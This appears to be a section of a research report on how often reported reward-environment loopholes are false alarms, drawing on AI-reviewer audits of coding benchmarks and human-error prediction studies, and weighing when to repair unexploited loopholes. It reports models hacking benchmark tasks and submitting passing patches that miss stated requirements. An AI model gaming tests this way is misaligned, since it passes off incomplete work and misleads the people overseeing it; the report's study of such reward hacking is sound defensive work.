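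A second AI reviewer agreed with 56 of the first reviewer's 60 "wrong" labels and marked 32 other reported loopholes as wrong. The share of reported loopholes that are wrong is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled these cases, and both reviewers belong to the same family of models.

The choice of rule mattered even more for DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and found that 542 (40%) departed from the reference solution on a stated requirement. After two AI screens and a strict AI review, 12 remained (0.9%). TestJack, a separate audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though it examined different models and attempts. Its rate is closer to 40% because it rejects any attempt that fails a new test the reference solution passes. The strict review probably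 misses some wrong answers, since it left 15 cases undecided. Evaluators should report undecided cases separately instead of counting them as correct or wrong.

### False alarms by human analysts

Researchers who predict human error have measured false alarms for longer. Their methods include SHERPA, a structured enumeration method much like HAZOP. The analyst breaks a job into steps, classifies each one (as an action or a check, for example), and goes through a fixed list of possible errors for that class. For an action, the list includes doing it too late, in the wrong direction or on the wrong object.

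In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues had eight graduate engineers predict the errors that pilots make during an automatic landing. They compared the predictions with a survey of 46 airline pilots, who reported 57 types of error that they or a colleague had made. The engineers' pooled list contained 52 of these and four that the pilots had not reported, which gives a recall of 91% and a precision of 93%.

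These figures look too good. Each analyst alone had at least 27 false alarms, and their precision averaged about 53%. A pooled list cannot contain fewer false alarms than any of the lists that went into it, so the two sets of results must count errors differently. The survey questions also came partly from the same breakdown of the landing that the analysts had used, which made matches more likely. Harris and colleagues describe the four extra predictions as errors "not yet reported", so even those may be real.

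In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber observed 75 purchases from a chocolate vending machine instead of using a survey. They found nine types of error, such as pressing the wrong number or forgetting the change. One group of 36 students predicted the errors after a general lecture on human error. Another 36 also learned TAFEI, a method that maps the states of a machine and considers only the wrong moves each state allows.

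| Group | Errors correctly predicted, of 9 | False alarms | False alarms as a share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lecture only | 2.8 | 1.8 | 39% |
| TAFEI, first attempt | 4.3 | 1.5 | 26% |
| TAFEI, third attempt | 5.4 | 2.2 | 29% |

In an earlier study, students who applied SHERPA to the same machine averaged 15.4 false alarms. Even if they had predicted all nine errors, 63% of their predictions would have been false alarms. The published false-alarm rate is about 20% because it divides false alarms by the number of possible errors that did not occur. That rate falls whenever someone adds unlikely errors to the list of possibilities. Like kappa, it requires a count of the possibilities that did not occur, which nobody has for an open-ended list of loopholes, so evaluators should report precision instead.

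SHERPA produces more false alarms because it offers up to ten kinds of error for every action, and beginners tend to include any that seem possible. Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, warn that "crying wolf" too often could ruin the method's credibility. HAZOP guide words could easily lead a reward analyst to over-report in the same way. TAFEI suggests a remedy, which is to check what the agent is able to do before listing possible failures. For example, if the agent has no permission to edit the test files, the analyst can rule out loopholes that require rewriting a test.

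Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that nobody happened to make. An error that occurs in 1% of purchases has a 47% chance of not appearing in a sample of 75. But in an earlier study of more than 300 ticket purchases on the London Underground, no new types of error appeared after the 75th, so the sample was probably large enough to catch the common ones. A loophole's absence from training logs is weaker evidence that it is a false alarm, because a model changes as it learns and may start to do things it did not do in the first thousand attempts.

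### Usability predictions designed to be tested

Cockton and Woolrych (2001), in *Understanding inspection methods*, found a much higher share of false alarms. Working in groups, 99 analysts judged the drawing tools of an office program against a short list of general principles, a method called heuristic evaluation. User testing then showed that 65% of the problems they predicted were false.

That figure is more reliable than most because the researchers designed the user tests around the predictions. For each prediction, Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004) explain in *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, the researchers work out what a user would have to do to run into the problem, then set a task that requires it. One prediction was that users would confuse unfilled shapes with white ones, because they look alike but need different handling, so the test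 asked users to draw an unfilled box around some objects and move it. If nobody has trouble under these conditions, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the prediction was wrong, not just untested.

Scripting a behaviour and scoring it with the reward directly tests whether a reported loophole exists. But usability researchers also count some real defects as false alarms. *Sale Must End* (Cockton and Woolrych, 2002) gives the example of misleading messages in a status bar, which do no harm if users never read them. A loophole that the model never tries is similar, but it would be a mistake to call it a false alarm. The next group of users will probably ignore the status bar too, whereas the next model may try the loophole.

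Analysts can also learn to drop weak predictions themselves. *Reconditioned Merchandise* (Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch) describes a report form that asks analysts how they found each problem and why they rejected others. Precision was 31% in the original study, 50% in a first trial of the form, and between 48% and 63% in a repeat. The later analysts examined a transport website instead of a drawing program, so the form may not account for all of the improvement. Analysts who scanned the site for problems raised more false alarms and rejected fewer of their own predictions than those who searched it systematically.

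### Whether to repair a loophole that nobody has exploited

One view is that unexploited findings waste effort. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro averaged about 50 minutes on each task they repaired or retired, so a long list of findings could take weeks. Models may also leave many loopholes unexploited. When Rajan told a model to attack DeepSWE, it hacked 9 of 112 tasks, but the strict review confirmed only 12 wrong answers among the 1,344 passing patches that models had submitted in ordinary use. In Zhang's experiment, rewarding faulty Python programs also did little measurable harm to a model's ability.

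Repairs can introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the confirmed hacks. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 rejected it. Training with such a test would penalise correct work. An AI judge classed seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed by the tests from one set of repairs, but running those tests confirmed only one fix.

The opposing view is that these findings are correct warnings about stronger models. Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks and Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 with the same tests, so at least 17 tasks contained loopholes that the weaker model had not found. A designer who had dismissed those loopholes as false alarms would have been unprepared for the stronger model. However, both models had instructions to cheat, and a model in training may not look as hard for loopholes.

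Which view is right depends on the costs. Let q be the chance that a finding is real, p the chance that a model will exploit it if it is, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of a repair, including the work of checking it. The repair is worthwhile if

q × p × L > C

Suppose q is 75%, p is 5% and a repair takes one hour. If an exploit would spoil a training run and take 200 hours of staff time to put right, the expected saving is 0.75 × 0.05 × 200 = 7.5 hours, so the designer should make the repair. If the loophole affects one task among thousands and an exploit would take only two hours to put right, the expected saving is under five minutes, and the designer can leave the loophole in place.

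The case for fixing a real loophole is stronger if the environment will be reused. If ten models train on it in turn and each has a 5% chance of exploiting the loophole, the chance that at least one does is 40%. The chance is higher if later models are better at finding loopholes.

Researchers in other fields weigh the two errors differently for the same reason. Harris and colleagues accept more false alarms in aviation if analysts also find more real errors. On a second attempt, one of their analysts went from 62 correct predictions to 98 and from 76 false alarms to 116, which is probably worthwhile for an aircraft. Cockton and Woolrych point out that people usually put up with problems in a program they have paid for, but a missed problem can put an online shop out of business because its customers can leave.

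If a real loophole is not yet worth repairing, designers can record which models have not exploited it and measure its exposure again before they train a stronger model.
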